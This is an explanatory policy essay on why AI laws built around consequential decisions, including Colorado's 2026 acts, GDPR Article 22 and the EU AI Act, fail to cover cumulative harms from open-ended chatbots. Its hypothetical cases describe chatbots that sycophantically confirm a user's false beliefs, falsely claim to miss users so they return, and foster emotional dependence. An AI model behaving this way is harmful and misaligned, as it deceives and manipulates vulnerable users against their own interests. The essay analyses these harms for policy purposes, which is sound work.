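# Why harms from open-ended conversational AI escape risk frameworks built around consequential decisions

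## How AI rules built around decisions work

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply when a computer system helps make a consequential decision about a person, such as whether a bank lends to her or an employer interviews her. A consequential decision is one that affects a person's access to work, housing, credit, insurance, education or health care. A decision-based framework is a law or risk scheme whose duties apply only when an AI system makes or influences such a decision. Colorado's AI statutes follow this pattern, and the European Union's AI Act comes close to it with Annex III, a list of high-risk uses.

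Open-ended conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT talk with users about anything, with no fixed task or set end, and some people talk with them every day for months. The harms that worry doctors, parents and regulators include encouragement of self-harm, gradual changes in belief, and emotional dependence, which means relying on a system for emotional needs so much that the user is distressed without it or neglects other relationships. All of these can develop without anyone making a decision about the user, in which case the duties in a decision-based framework never apply.

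### The parts of a decision

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In California, businesses that use automated technology to make "significant decisions" must meet special requirements from January 1, 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

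Rules like these assume a decision-maker, a person the decision concerns, an outcome, and a moment when the outcome arrives. A loan has all four, as in the online bank example from the European Commission's guidance page for organizations, *Are there restrictions on the use of automated decision-making?* A client enters her data, and an algorithm calculates whether the bank should offer her a loan and at what interest rate. The bank must review the result before passing it on, and must tell her that she may give her opinion and contest the decision.

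A man who has not applied for anything might still talk to a general-purpose chatbot every night for three months about his quarrels with his family. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a similar user, who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges his distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many sessions, the replies keep confirming the same story, and he finds it harder to consider other explanations. The scenario is hypothetical, but it is a fair test of how much the loan applicant's protections could help him.

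California's rules require a business to give notice before it uses the technology to make a decision. As the National Law Review's *California Set to Implement New Privacy Regulations* (2025) summarizes them, the business must explain in plain language the specific purpose of the technology, the kinds of personal information that affect its output, and how it turns that output into a decision. "To make a significant decision" is too generic a purpose. The business must also describe how it will decide about people who opt out. The applicant can act on all of this. The chatbot's provider could tell the nightly user that he is talking to a machine, which may be worth doing, but it could not tell him on the first evening what three months of conversation will be for. He can opt out only by ending the conversations, which is hard for a person who has become dependent.

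An explanation starts from an outcome and traces how it came about. The refused applicant may ask how the system processed her information and how the bank used the result, and she may learn that her debts were too high for her income. An engineer could perhaps roughly explain one chatbot reply from the messages before it. But after three months, the user's trouble is that he no longer phones his brother. That was never an output of the system, so an account of its logic does not explain it.

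People can seek a correction only when an input or a result is wrong. Article 22 includes a right to express a point of view and contest the decision, and in California the person who hears an appeal must consider the relevant information that the consumer supplies. An applicant whose file shows somebody else's unpaid debt can therefore point to the error. For the nightly user, the nearest equivalent to that file is the chatbot's memory, if the product carries information from one session to the next. Li and colleagues note that a mistaken assumption can persist this way, and they want users to be able to review what a system has stored and challenge its inferences. That would help a man whose chatbot has wrongly recorded that his brother stole from him, but not if every stored fact is true and the harm comes from months of replies that repeat the same bleak conclusion based on those facts.

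Human review is the safeguard that most clearly depends on a decision. A California business can avoid offering an opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a person who knows how to interpret the system's output and has the authority to change the decision. A loan officer, for example, can reverse a denial. But if a reviewer at the chatbot company reads all ninety transcripts and finds each reply kind and reasonable, the reviewer has no decision to overturn. The company could employ people to watch for signs of danger and step in, but that would be supervising the product's behavior, which a right of appeal does not provide for.

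Article 22 requires a decision, even when automated processing significantly affects someone. The European Commission reads "significantly affects" broadly, to include processing that influences people's "personal circumstances, their behaviour or their choices", and three months of conversation with a chatbot may well do that. A lawyer might argue that each reply is also a decision because it is, in a loose sense, an automated choice about what to tell the user. But a court that accepted this argument would be giving users a right to contest individual answers.

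California's regulator narrowed its rules while drafting them. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency removed profiling for behavioral advertising, specified that advertising to a consumer is not a significant decision, and limited its definition of automated decision-making technology to uses without human involvement. It gave simpler implementation for businesses as a main reason and left itself room to revisit the definitions. One duty still applies beyond decisions. A business that processes sensitive personal information must, with some exceptions for employers, assess the risks to consumers' privacy. A chatbot company could fall under that duty, but users can become dependent on a chatbot even if it fully protects their privacy.

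### The case for regulating by use

There is good reason to attach legal duties to how AI is used. The same language model may rank job applicants and suggest soup recipes, but only the ranking can deprive somebody of a livelihood. A law that regulates uses can require an audit and an appeal procedure from the employer without imposing either on the cook. Rules for the model itself would have to treat both uses alike, and would probably burden the cook too much or the employer too little.

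Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why the approach suits decision tools well. Systems for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening differ technically, but they are all used to make decisions, so they raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability. One set of protections can therefore cover them all. They are also comparatively easy to test, because a developer can hold back past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and compare the system's predictions with what happened. Developer and customer both know what the tool is for, which makes its harms easier to foresee, and legal liability is usually limited to harms that could be foreseen.

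General-purpose AI has no such common purpose. In Wang and colleagues' examples, the concern is unsuitable material in children's stories, invented facts and leaked confidences in legal documents, and security flaws in computer code. A rule for the underlying model has to ignore these differences, so regulators fall back on properties they can measure, such as the computing power used in training. Wang and colleagues call the resulting regulation "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A computing threshold can cover a harmless climate model while missing a misinformation bot that took little computing power to train.

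Companies can also design around technical definitions. When European law on genetically modified crops singled out recombinant DNA technology, seed producers turned to methods the definition did not cover, using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. Those methods may carry comparable or greater risks.

This is a strong argument against regulating AI by its technical specifications, but a much weaker one for regulating only decisions. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators look at the applications *and consequences* of AI systems. Emotional dependence is a consequence, so a legislature could write a rule about it without mentioning computing power. Existing rules leave out the nightly user because they take a narrower approach. They list the uses they cover in advance, and most of those uses are decisions. This works when a bank or an employer has chosen a use and can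 be held accountable for it, but in an open-ended conversation the user chooses the use and may change it with every message.

### What an open-ended conversation lacks

The bank makes a decision and the applicant bears the result, whereas the nightly user makes his own decisions, such as skipping a family dinner or putting off seeing a doctor. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, describe a user who relies too heavily on an empathetic model for mental health support and so delays getting professional help. In that case, the patient made the consequential choice about health care. Decision-based frameworks protect people against the power that institutions hold over them, but do little for a person whose own judgment has shifted. Lawmakers also have reason to be wary of overriding adults' own choices.

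A refusal also has a specific date, and the person refused can appeal. In California, the business then has ten business days to confirm receipt of the appeal and 45 calendar days to respond, unless it extends that period. No single night in the three months can be identified as the date of the injury. The user may have slept better after the first week and been badly isolated by the twelfth, and choosing any date in between would be arbitrary.

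Conversational systems are also hard to classify by purpose. A credit model estimates credit risk, but a conversation can move from a tax form to a quarrel to a bereavement within an hour. A regulator who sorted systems by purpose would have to reclassify a conversational system each time its use changed. Li and colleagues point out that when a system carries information across such topics, an inference from one can shape its advice on another.

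A loan refusal can be wrong on its own, for example because the applicant would have repaid. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two ways a conversation can be harmful without a single identifiable error like this. Harmful behavior may be compositional, meaning that each reply looks benign but repetition makes them harmful, as with nightly reassurance. It may also be emergent, meaning that it appears only after several exchanges. They cite research in which models expressed selfhood, emotion or relationship disproportionately later in conversations and seldom in the opening reply. That is evidence about how models behave, not about how their replies affect people. Ibrahim and colleagues also make this distinction, noting that an evaluator can classify a reply as friendly without learning whether it fostered dependence.

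### Cumulative harm and trajectory neglect

Ibrahim and colleagues call such effects "interaction harms", which include unsuitable one-sided attachments, social manipulation and overreliance on a system's reasoning. Weidinger and colleagues had already argued, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), that evaluators should study a system's effects on the people who interact with it as well as the system in isolation. Interaction harms became a separate category once researchers noticed how rarely anyone tested for them. In most safety evaluations, evaluators scored one reply to one prompt, assumed all users were alike, and didn't measure how the text affected the reader.

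Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) widened the idea into "accumulative AI risk", which "develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence, or feedback of user–AI interactions". Cumulative harm is harm that arises this way, even if each exchange is acceptable alone. Finding it requires looking at the trajectory, which is the course of a user's exchanges with a system over time and the accompanying changes in the user. A chat log records only part of a trajectory, because the user's interpretation, advice from other people and events elsewhere in their life also affect what they do next.

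Harm can accumulate across conversations in ways that a count of small faults would miss. Repeating a claim can make it seem more credible. A request can have more influence once the user trusts the system, and details the user disclosed on separate evenings can reveal much more when combined. The order of replies also matters, because a later reply may correct an earlier one.

Li and colleagues compare the process with social media, where a service observes a user's behavior, infers something about the user, adapts what it shows, and observes again. While a feed mostly ranks existing posts, a chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection, and the user often supplies the reasons and fears that make the next answer fit better. Persistent memory can extend this loop over months, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, could sustain it. Li and colleagues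 offer this tighter loop as a hypothesis about design and say they have not shown that its effects are larger than those of social media.

Their central claim, the Trajectory Neglect Thesis, is that safety work focused on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents will underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. Evaluators make this mistake when they sample a system's replies, find none unacceptable, and conclude that the system is safe for sustained use. Longer test conversations do not fix this mistake if the evaluators still grade only the final answer.

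They give three reasons why such harm is hard to see.

- **Salience.** Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and show it to a regulator, just as the applicant can produce her letter of refusal. A slow loss of confidence, or of willingness to hear other views, leaves no comparable document.
- **Attribution.** The bank's refusal is the bank's act. If the nightly user grows lonelier, the chatbot may have contributed to his isolation, or he may have turned to it because he was already isolated, or both. That one came before the other does not settle which.
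- **Measurement.** An output test has a clear target and a repeatable score. A study of people has to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and its average can hide a subgroup that came to harm. Li and colleagues mention research on adolescents in which social media use went with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

This position paper presents no new data. Its comparison with social media suggests mechanisms to investigate but does not show that chatbots produce the same results. The paper points out that tests of single replies cannot establish that months of use are safe, which is true whether or not chatbots affect people as social media does.

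The thesis also does not imply that long or frequent use is bad for people. Advice is supposed to change minds, and repetition helps people learn. Li and colleagues cite studies in which users of AI companions reported momentary reductions in loneliness. An assessor who calls a trajectory harmful has to name an adverse outcome and examine its relation to the use. A legal trigger based on hours or messages would be easy to administer, but it would cover the language student as well as the man who has stopped phoning his brother. Li and colleagues doubt that limits on conversation length would address all the mechanisms they describe. They would scale the evidence required to a product's role, so a persistent personal adviser would need more than a tool for one isolated task. This keeps the proportionality that makes regulation by use attractive. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, because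 a company can often detect a pattern only by retaining and analyzing a user's most private conversations.

Some frameworks are triggered by the risk of catastrophe rather than by a decision, and they can also miss cumulative harm. California's Senate Bill 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harm". The voluntary frameworks of the developers OpenAI and Anthropic also propose evaluations for misuse and catastrophic risk. Rules of this type can cover the model that the nightly user talks to, but his injury is far too small to reach the threshold, and a threshold set for a single disaster does not add his case to thousands of others. Wang and colleagues would reserve technical rules of this sort for risks that are severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The evidence on cumulative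 harm is weakest on attribution.

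## Colorado's two AI laws of May 2026

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (Senate Bill 26-189) on May 14, 2026, and the Chatbot Safety Act (House Bill 26-1263) on May 29. Companies must comply with both from January 1, 2027. SB 26-189 is based on decisions and exempts most chatbots. HB 26-1263 covers them and gives children a good deal of protection against emotional dependence. It gives adults little beyond reminders that the chatbot is a machine and a procedure that starts if they mention suicide or self-harm.

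### SB 26-189 and its exemption for chatbots

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a consequential decision as "a decision, determination, or action made about a consumer" that relates to the person's access to, eligibility for, selection for, or compensation in one of seven domains. The domains are education, employment, the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. A decision about price or terms also counts if it is likely to prevent or seriously delay access to one of these. The bill excludes advertising, search, product recommendations and content moderation.

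The law applies when automated technology "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring applicants. A business that uses technology this way must notify people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the business has thirty days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person may then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask a human to reconsider.

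Legislators exempted technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to provide information, make referrals or recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. The exemption has two conditions:

- Nobody may contract for, advertise, market, configure or intend the technology for use in a consequential decision.
- The technology must have an acceptable use policy that prohibits people from using its content in a consequential decision.

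The exemption is sensible in a law about access to services. A bank's website may have an assistant that explains fixed-rate mortgages. Some customers who use it will later be refused a loan, but the assistant had no part in those refusals. Without the exemption, the bank's lawyers might have to consider whether any of the assistant's answers had influenced a refusal. The first condition also stops an employer from evading the law by putting its screening tool behind a chat window, because the employer has still configured the tool to make hiring decisions. An employer that pastes applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking probably loses the exemption too, since the condition covers what any "person" intends. But the chatbot's developer would have to provide documentation only if someone had marketed, configured or licensed the system for such decisions.

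Both conditions concern how other people use a chatbot's output in decisions about a consumer, not how the output affects the consumer who reads it. A provider can satisfy the second with one sentence in its terms of use, and a chatbot that encourages a user to cut off his family meets both as easily as the mortgage assistant does.

### What the repealed act did about chatbots

SB 26-189 replaced the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act. The earlier law placed its main duties on "high-risk" systems, those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. It excluded chatbots only if their acceptable use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The 2026 exclusion instead requires the policy to prohibit use in consequential decisions, and it no longer mentions harmful content.

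Chatbot users lost little from this. Even without such a policy, the main duties of the 2024 act did not apply to a chatbot unless it was a substantial factor in a decision. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes that the new law also omits the old one's risk-management programs, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. But those provisions targeted algorithmic discrimination, so a company could have complied with all of them without asking whether its users were becoming dependent.

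One part of the 2024 act applied even when no consequential decision was involved. Companies had to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. SB 26-189 has no such general duty, but HB 26-1263 includes a version of it for chatbots.

### HB 26-1263, a law about a product

The Center Square's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots* reports that when the House took up the bill in April, Representative Sean Camacho, one of its sponsors, complained that chatbots had no legal duty to consider a user's well-being and that Colorado law did not address the matter. The bill addressed this by regulating a type of product. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), defines a conversational AI service as an AI system open to the general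 public that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through adaptive text, images or sound. This definition does not depend on the user's purpose, so the act still applies when the conversation changes subject.

The word "primarily" may cause arguments, because a company could contend that its assistant mainly writes code or finds information and converses only to do so. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* also adds an exclusion for features inside other software that are not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotionally dependent interaction. The exclusion would plausibly cover the help assistant in an accounting program, even if a user came to rely on it emotionally, because the test is what the feature was designed for. The wording is also circular, because a feature qualifies for the exclusion only if it is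 not a conversational AI service, which is what the definition is supposed to determine.

Under the act, operators, the companies that offer these services, have some duties toward every user. They must disclose that the user is talking to AI. They need a protocol for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or intent to self-harm, which must include referring the user to a crisis service. They may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals, including doctors, lawyers and therapists. They must also report to the attorney general every year on their crisis protocols. The first reports are due on July 1, 2027, and the state must publish them, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), the final fiscal note on the act.

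Further duties depend on the user's age. Operators must estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. Once an operator knows that a user is a minor, it may not offer points or similar rewards to encourage engagement. It must also take measures against sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence, and provide tools for the minor or a parent to manage privacy and account settings.

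Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* explains that operators need "technically feasible measures" against sexually explicit content but only "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports. Read literally, "simulates" describes a chatbot that pretends to need the user, for instance by telling a girl that it was lonely while she was at school. But a girl can also become dependent on a chatbot that never does this and is just patient, flattering and always available. Summaries of the act read it more broadly. The Colorado House Democrats describe a duty to prevent chatbots from creating emotional dependence through false claims to be human, romantic or sexual conversation, or role-play. Even on that reading, operators have to control certain kinds of output but need not find out whether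 a particular child has become dependent.

The attorney general's draft rules from August 2026 would make a user's history relevant in two places. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defines a "continuous" interaction as a sequence of exchanges that regularly persists despite pauses, possibly across several conversation threads or chatbot profiles. An operator applying the act's disclosure rules therefore could not treat each new chat window as a new interaction. The draft also defines "repeated or severe crisis indicators", a phrase from the act's crisis provisions, to include signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm risk that recur throughout a user's interactions, even if no single message indicates a severe risk. Operators would judge severity with a scientifically validated method, such as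 the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale.

Both definitions account for harm that can build up over a series of exchanges. But the first affects only reminders that the user is talking to AI, and the second concerns only suicide and self-harm. A user who grows steadily more isolated without mentioning suicide or self-harm would not trigger the second.

### Three users under both laws

Three hypothetical users illustrate the differences. The first is a 15-year-old girl who talks to a companion chatbot every night. The second is the man from the earlier example, who has come to depend on a chatbot and no longer phones his brother. The third is a woman who wrongly believes that her coworkers are plotting to get her fired, and whose chatbot keeps agreeing with her. The table assumes that HB 26-1263 covers all three services and that the girl's operator knows her age.

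| Protection | 15-year-old | Dependent adult | Adult with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, correction and human review (SB 26-189) | No | No | No |
| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crisis protocol | If she mentions suicide or self-harm | If he does | If she does |
| No posing as a licensed professional | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No rewards for engagement | Yes | No | No |
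| Measures against simulated emotional dependence | Yes | No | No |
| Privacy and account tools | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to challenge a false belief | No | No | No |

The girl has the most protection, provided the operator knows her age. If she enters a false birth date and the operator's age estimate is consistent with it, she may get only the protection an adult gets. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) addresses part of this problem by setting out how the department will judge whether an operator willfully disregarded clear and convincing information that a user was a minor. An operator would have trouble claiming ignorance if its chatbot had discussed ninth-grade homework with her for weeks.

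The dependent man will see repeated notices that he is talking to AI. These would help someone who thought the chatbot was human, but he has known since the first evening that it is AI and relies on it anyway. The operator is allowed to reward him with points for a hundred-night streak, which it could not do for the girl, and to let the chatbot tell him that it misses him when he is away. The crisis protocol could help him if he mentioned suicide or self-harm, but by then he might have been dependent for months.

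The woman could be harmed within a covered domain without triggering SB 26-189. Suppose the chatbot advises her to resign before her coworkers can act, and she does. She has lost her job, and employment is one of the seven domains. But the natural-language exemption expressly includes recommendations, so if the provider has met the two conditions, a lawyer could not successfully argue that she made a decision about herself under the influence of an automated recommendation. HB 26-1263 bars the chatbot from posing as her therapist or lawyer but still allows it to agree with her every night as an ordinary chatbot.

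SB 26-189 would protect either adult once somebody else made a decision about them. If a landlord ran the man's chat logs through a scoring tool and refused him an apartment because of the score, he could find out what data the tool had used, correct errors in it, and ask for human review. The same conversations would then have legal consequences because they had hurt his chances of renting a home.

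For adults, the two laws do not cover emotional dependence itself, the design features that encourage it, or the gradual confirmation of false beliefs. Camacho's complaint that there is no duty to consider users' well-being still largely holds for them. One reason for this restraint is respect for adults' own choices. Another is that a duty to challenge false beliefs would require someone to decide which beliefs are false, and a state that did so would risk violating free-speech rights. Legislators were aware of that risk and added a clause to HB 26-1263 stating that the law does not authorize content moderation inconsistent with the US Constitution. These reasons are much weaker objections to a ban on engagement rewards for adults, which would not restrict what a chatbot or its user may discuss.

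Neither act prevents people from using other laws. SB 26-189 expressly preserves existing remedies, including product liability, though a lawsuit usually comes after the injury.

### Objections to the chatbot law

The bill's best-known opponent, Cynthia Montoya, thought it too weak. Her 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta, died by suicide in November 2023. Montoya said that a chatbot had sexually groomed Juliana and had done nothing when she shared suicidal thoughts. The Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* reported Montoya's call for a veto in May 2026. She objected mainly to the phrase "technically feasible", which she thought gave companies too much power to decide whether they had to protect children. She argued that companies should keep their products off the market if they could not prevent them from exploiting children.

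Her state senator, Kyle Mullica, had already secured an amendment requiring chatbots to shut down conversations that turned sexually explicit, including when the chatbot started it. He also voted for a failed amendment to address the "technically feasible" language. Mullica said he was sorry that Montoya still opposed the bill. He acknowledged that there was more work to do but said legislators should act in the meantime.

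Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group that backed the bill, read the disputed phrase the other way, arguing that feasibility depends only on whether a system is capable of something, regardless of economic or operational considerations. If courts accept that reading, the standard is strict, because a company could not use expense as a defense. But the reading does not fully answer Montoya, because the company usually knows far more than the state about what its system can do, and an official trying to prove that a safeguard was feasible may have to rely on the company's own engineers. The argument also applies only to the standard for sexual content. For emotional dependence, the standard is "reasonable measures", and a company can more easily argue that an expensive safeguard was unreasonable.

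Child-safety advocates were divided. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026), which records a House committee hearing on March 26, lists Montoya, another individual witness and the National Parents Union among the opponents. Healthier Colorado and the state's parent-teacher association testified in favor. The committee approved the bill 10 to 3. The Senate later passed it 24 to 11, and the House agreed to the final version 42 to 22.

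Industry groups were more concerned with the bill's scope. The Colorado Sun reported that, as of February, the Colorado Technology Association had not taken a position and no company had registered to lobby against the bill. By the March hearing, the Colorado Bankers Association and the Colorado Hospital Association wanted amendments. Their members may run chatbots that answer questions about accounts or appointments, and a broad definition could have put those chatbots under the same rules as companion chatbots. The Senate committee's exclusion for features not designed for companionship partly addresses that concern, though its wording is circular.

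During the rulemaking, the technology trade group NetChoice asked the attorney general to base definitions in both acts on existing law, pointing to the Colorado Privacy Act and federal rules on credit and consumer reports. It warned that rules which departed from them would produce duplicate notices. This is good advice for SB 26-189, and legislators had partly anticipated it. A lender that must send a federal notice about a refused loan need not send a second one if the first contains what Colorado requires. The advice is less useful for HB 26-1263 because the federal laws NetChoice cites deal with decisions about credit and similar matters, and so offer no model for a rule on emotional dependence.

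### The attorney general's rules and the litigation

Attorney General Phil Weiser's office filed its proposed rules for both acts on August 11, 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a public hearing for October 26, which was also the deadline for written comments unless the hearing ran longer. The department could still change the draft after that. SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027.

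The largest open question about SB 26-189 was the meaning of "materially influence", for which the department offered two standards. The first excludes a factor only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", while the second excludes anything that was not a substantial factor. If a hiring manager interviews ten candidates, checks their references, and then glances at an automated score that slightly favors one of them, the score would probably count under the first standard. Under the second, the employer could argue that the interviews and references mattered far more. The choice could change how many job applicants the law protects, but it makes no difference to the three chatbot users, because both standards apply only when somebody is making a decision about the person.

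For chatbots, the draft rules would mostly clarify duties already in the act. The department wants to let operators improve their disclosure notices by testing whether users remain aware that they are talking to AI. To decide whether a chatbot is posing as a professional, it would consider what a reasonable user would believe, and it would try to distinguish false claims from role-play and fiction. The annual reports could become the most useful part for measuring harm. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the act lets the attorney general require any additional metrics needed to judge whether safeguards and response protocols work. But reports that count only crisis referrals would omit dependent adults who never mention suicide or self-harm.

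Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the 2024 act, and on April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The old act was due to take effect on June 30, six months before its replacement. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce it in the interim, so the old act's disclosure duty for chatbots had no practical effect. The law firm also notes that a Trump administration executive order challenging state AI laws has complicated matters. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's pending case could still delay SB 26-189. HB 26-1263 does not require the attorney general to adopt rules, so operators' duties under it begin on January 1, 2027, even if the chatbot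 rules are late.

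## The EU AI Act and conversational AI

Colorado's decision law expressly exempts most chatbots, but the European Union's AI Act does not. The Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, sorts AI systems into four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems that must be transparent, and everything else. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT normally belongs to the third tier, where the provider's main duty is to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The Act also bans some forms of manipulation, whatever a system is for. This ban could protect users much more than the disclosure duty does, but like Colorado's law, it depends on a decision, in this case one made by the user.

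### Annex III and intended purpose

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, meet standards for their data and allow for human oversight. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the annex covers biometric systems and systems for specific purposes in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, and access to public and private services. The list includes credit scoring and risk assessment for life and health insurance.

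Whether a system belongs on the Annex III list depends on its intended purpose, the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The maker of a hiring tool has to name a specific use to sell it, but general-purpose chatbots are offered as help with anything. Even if a provider stated friendship or consolation as the purpose, Annex III has no entry for either.

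Some companion chatbots may still be high-risk because Annex III includes emotion recognition, even in systems that people use privately at home. The rules on emotion recognition concern inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or facial expression, according to the German regulator's overview, *Prohibited practices* (Bundesnetzagentur). A companion that infers sadness from a user's tone of voice could therefore fall under these rules, but one that infers it from typed words would not. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) distinguishes emotion recognition from "emulated empathy", a chatbot's ability to respond as if it understood and cared. The paper argues that regulators have concentrated on emotion recognition, while emulated empathy may do more to make users confide in a chatbot and depend on it.

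The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The delay matters a good deal to job applicants and borrowers but changes little for chatbot users, since the duties would not have covered most chatbots. The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2, 2025.

### The duty to disclose

Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. Like Colorado's notices, this does little for people who use a chatbot every night, because they already know it is AI. Teo and colleagues point out that people can experience a bond with a chatbot as real while knowing it is artificial, and that disclosure rules rest on the assumption that users act on facts rather than feelings.

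Teo and colleagues also see a problem when a chatbot is labelled as AI but sighs, takes a breath or tells stories about its childhood. They would like companies to be open about how they train their chatbots and about the possible benefits and dangers of using them. A user who learned in the first week that people often come to rely on the product could act on that information, which the label "AI" alone does not provide.

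Disclosure does not exempt the company from the Act's other rules. The European Commission accepts that a chatbot may distort people's behavior despite a notice, and that Article 5 may then apply.

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique substantially reduces a person's ability to make an informed choice, causes them to "take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. There must also be a plausible causal link between these conditions. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

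Two users from the Colorado comparison are useful test cases: the man who depends on a chatbot and no longer phones his brother, and the woman whose chatbot keeps agreeing that her coworkers are plotting to get her fired.

A chatbot can use a manipulative technique even if nobody at the company meant it to. The European Commission notes that a system may learn manipulation from its training data, or from training that rewards responses people like. If the man's chatbot tells him that it was lonely without him, a regulator could call this deceptive, since the statement is false and tends to bring him back. He knows he is talking to a machine, but that would not matter, because the ban extends to influence that people notice but cannot resist. The ban is much harder to apply to a chatbot that is simply patient, kind and available at any hour. Those qualities may make him dependent, but they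 also make the product useful, and a good telephone helpline has them too.

The woman's chatbot gives her false information, and under the guidelines deception requires only the effect of deceiving someone. The Commission also describes a feedback loop, closely matching her situation, in which deception and manipulation combine to make a person less and less likely to question what she hears. But the Commission excludes manipulative behavior that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It takes a similar view of false statements that a language model produces by accident. A chatbot may habitually agree with users across thousands of conversations without anyone having planned it. The guidelines do not settle whether such a habit is incidental, and how well the ban protects against gradual belief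 change depends largely on the answer.

Impaired judgment describes the woman better than the man. The European Commission expressly includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, so a regulator could argue that months of agreement have left her unable to weigh the evidence about her coworkers. If the chatbot had instead openly tried to talk her out of her suspicion, with accurate information and reasons she could check, the Commission would regard that as lawful persuasion, even though it would also have been changing her beliefs.

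The man may understand his situation well. He knows he has stopped phoning his brother, and he prefers the chatbot. A regulator could reply that, under the Commission's definition, an informed decision includes knowing how a system may affect one's behavior, and that nobody warned him how much he would come to rely on it. This argument is reasonable, but it might fail if the provider had clearly warned him at sign-up.

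The decision requirement is hardest to meet in cases of dependence. If the woman resigns because the chatbot has convinced her that she is about to lose her job, she has made a decision on a particular day, and an investigator can ask whether she would have made it otherwise. Until she resigns, she has only a false belief, however miserable it makes her. The man never decides to give up his brother. He misses a call one week and another the next, and after three months they are no longer in touch.

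The European Commission's guidelines relax this condition. The Act refers to a decision, but the guidelines refer to causing people "to behave in a way or to take a decision" that they would otherwise have avoided. On that wording, a change in the man's habits would be enough. This is a sensible reading of a rule about distorted behavior, but the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say, could hold to the text of the Act. A lawyer who wanted to stay within that text might divide the three months into small decisions, such as each evening's choice to open the app instead of going out. The lawyer would then have to show that the man would have gone out if the chatbot had not existed, which would be hard because many lonely people stay at home without one.

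The Commission accepts that psychological harm may build up over time and may not be apparent at first. In judging whether harm is significant, it would consider cumulative effects, how long the harm lasts, whether it can be reversed, and how vulnerable the affected people are. It adds that the ban does not depend on when the harm appears, and gives addiction-like behavior as an example.

One of the Commission's examples of a banned system is a companion app that uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make users dependent, "potentially causing significant harms, such as suicidal behaviours". This treats dependence mainly as a cause of other harms. A later example, which the ban does not cover, is a companion app that is also humanlike and engaging but is not likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency". That wording implies that dependence can itself be a harm,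 but the Commission does not explain when attachment becomes unhealthy. The two apps could have almost the same design, and a provider might not know which one it had built until people had used it for months.

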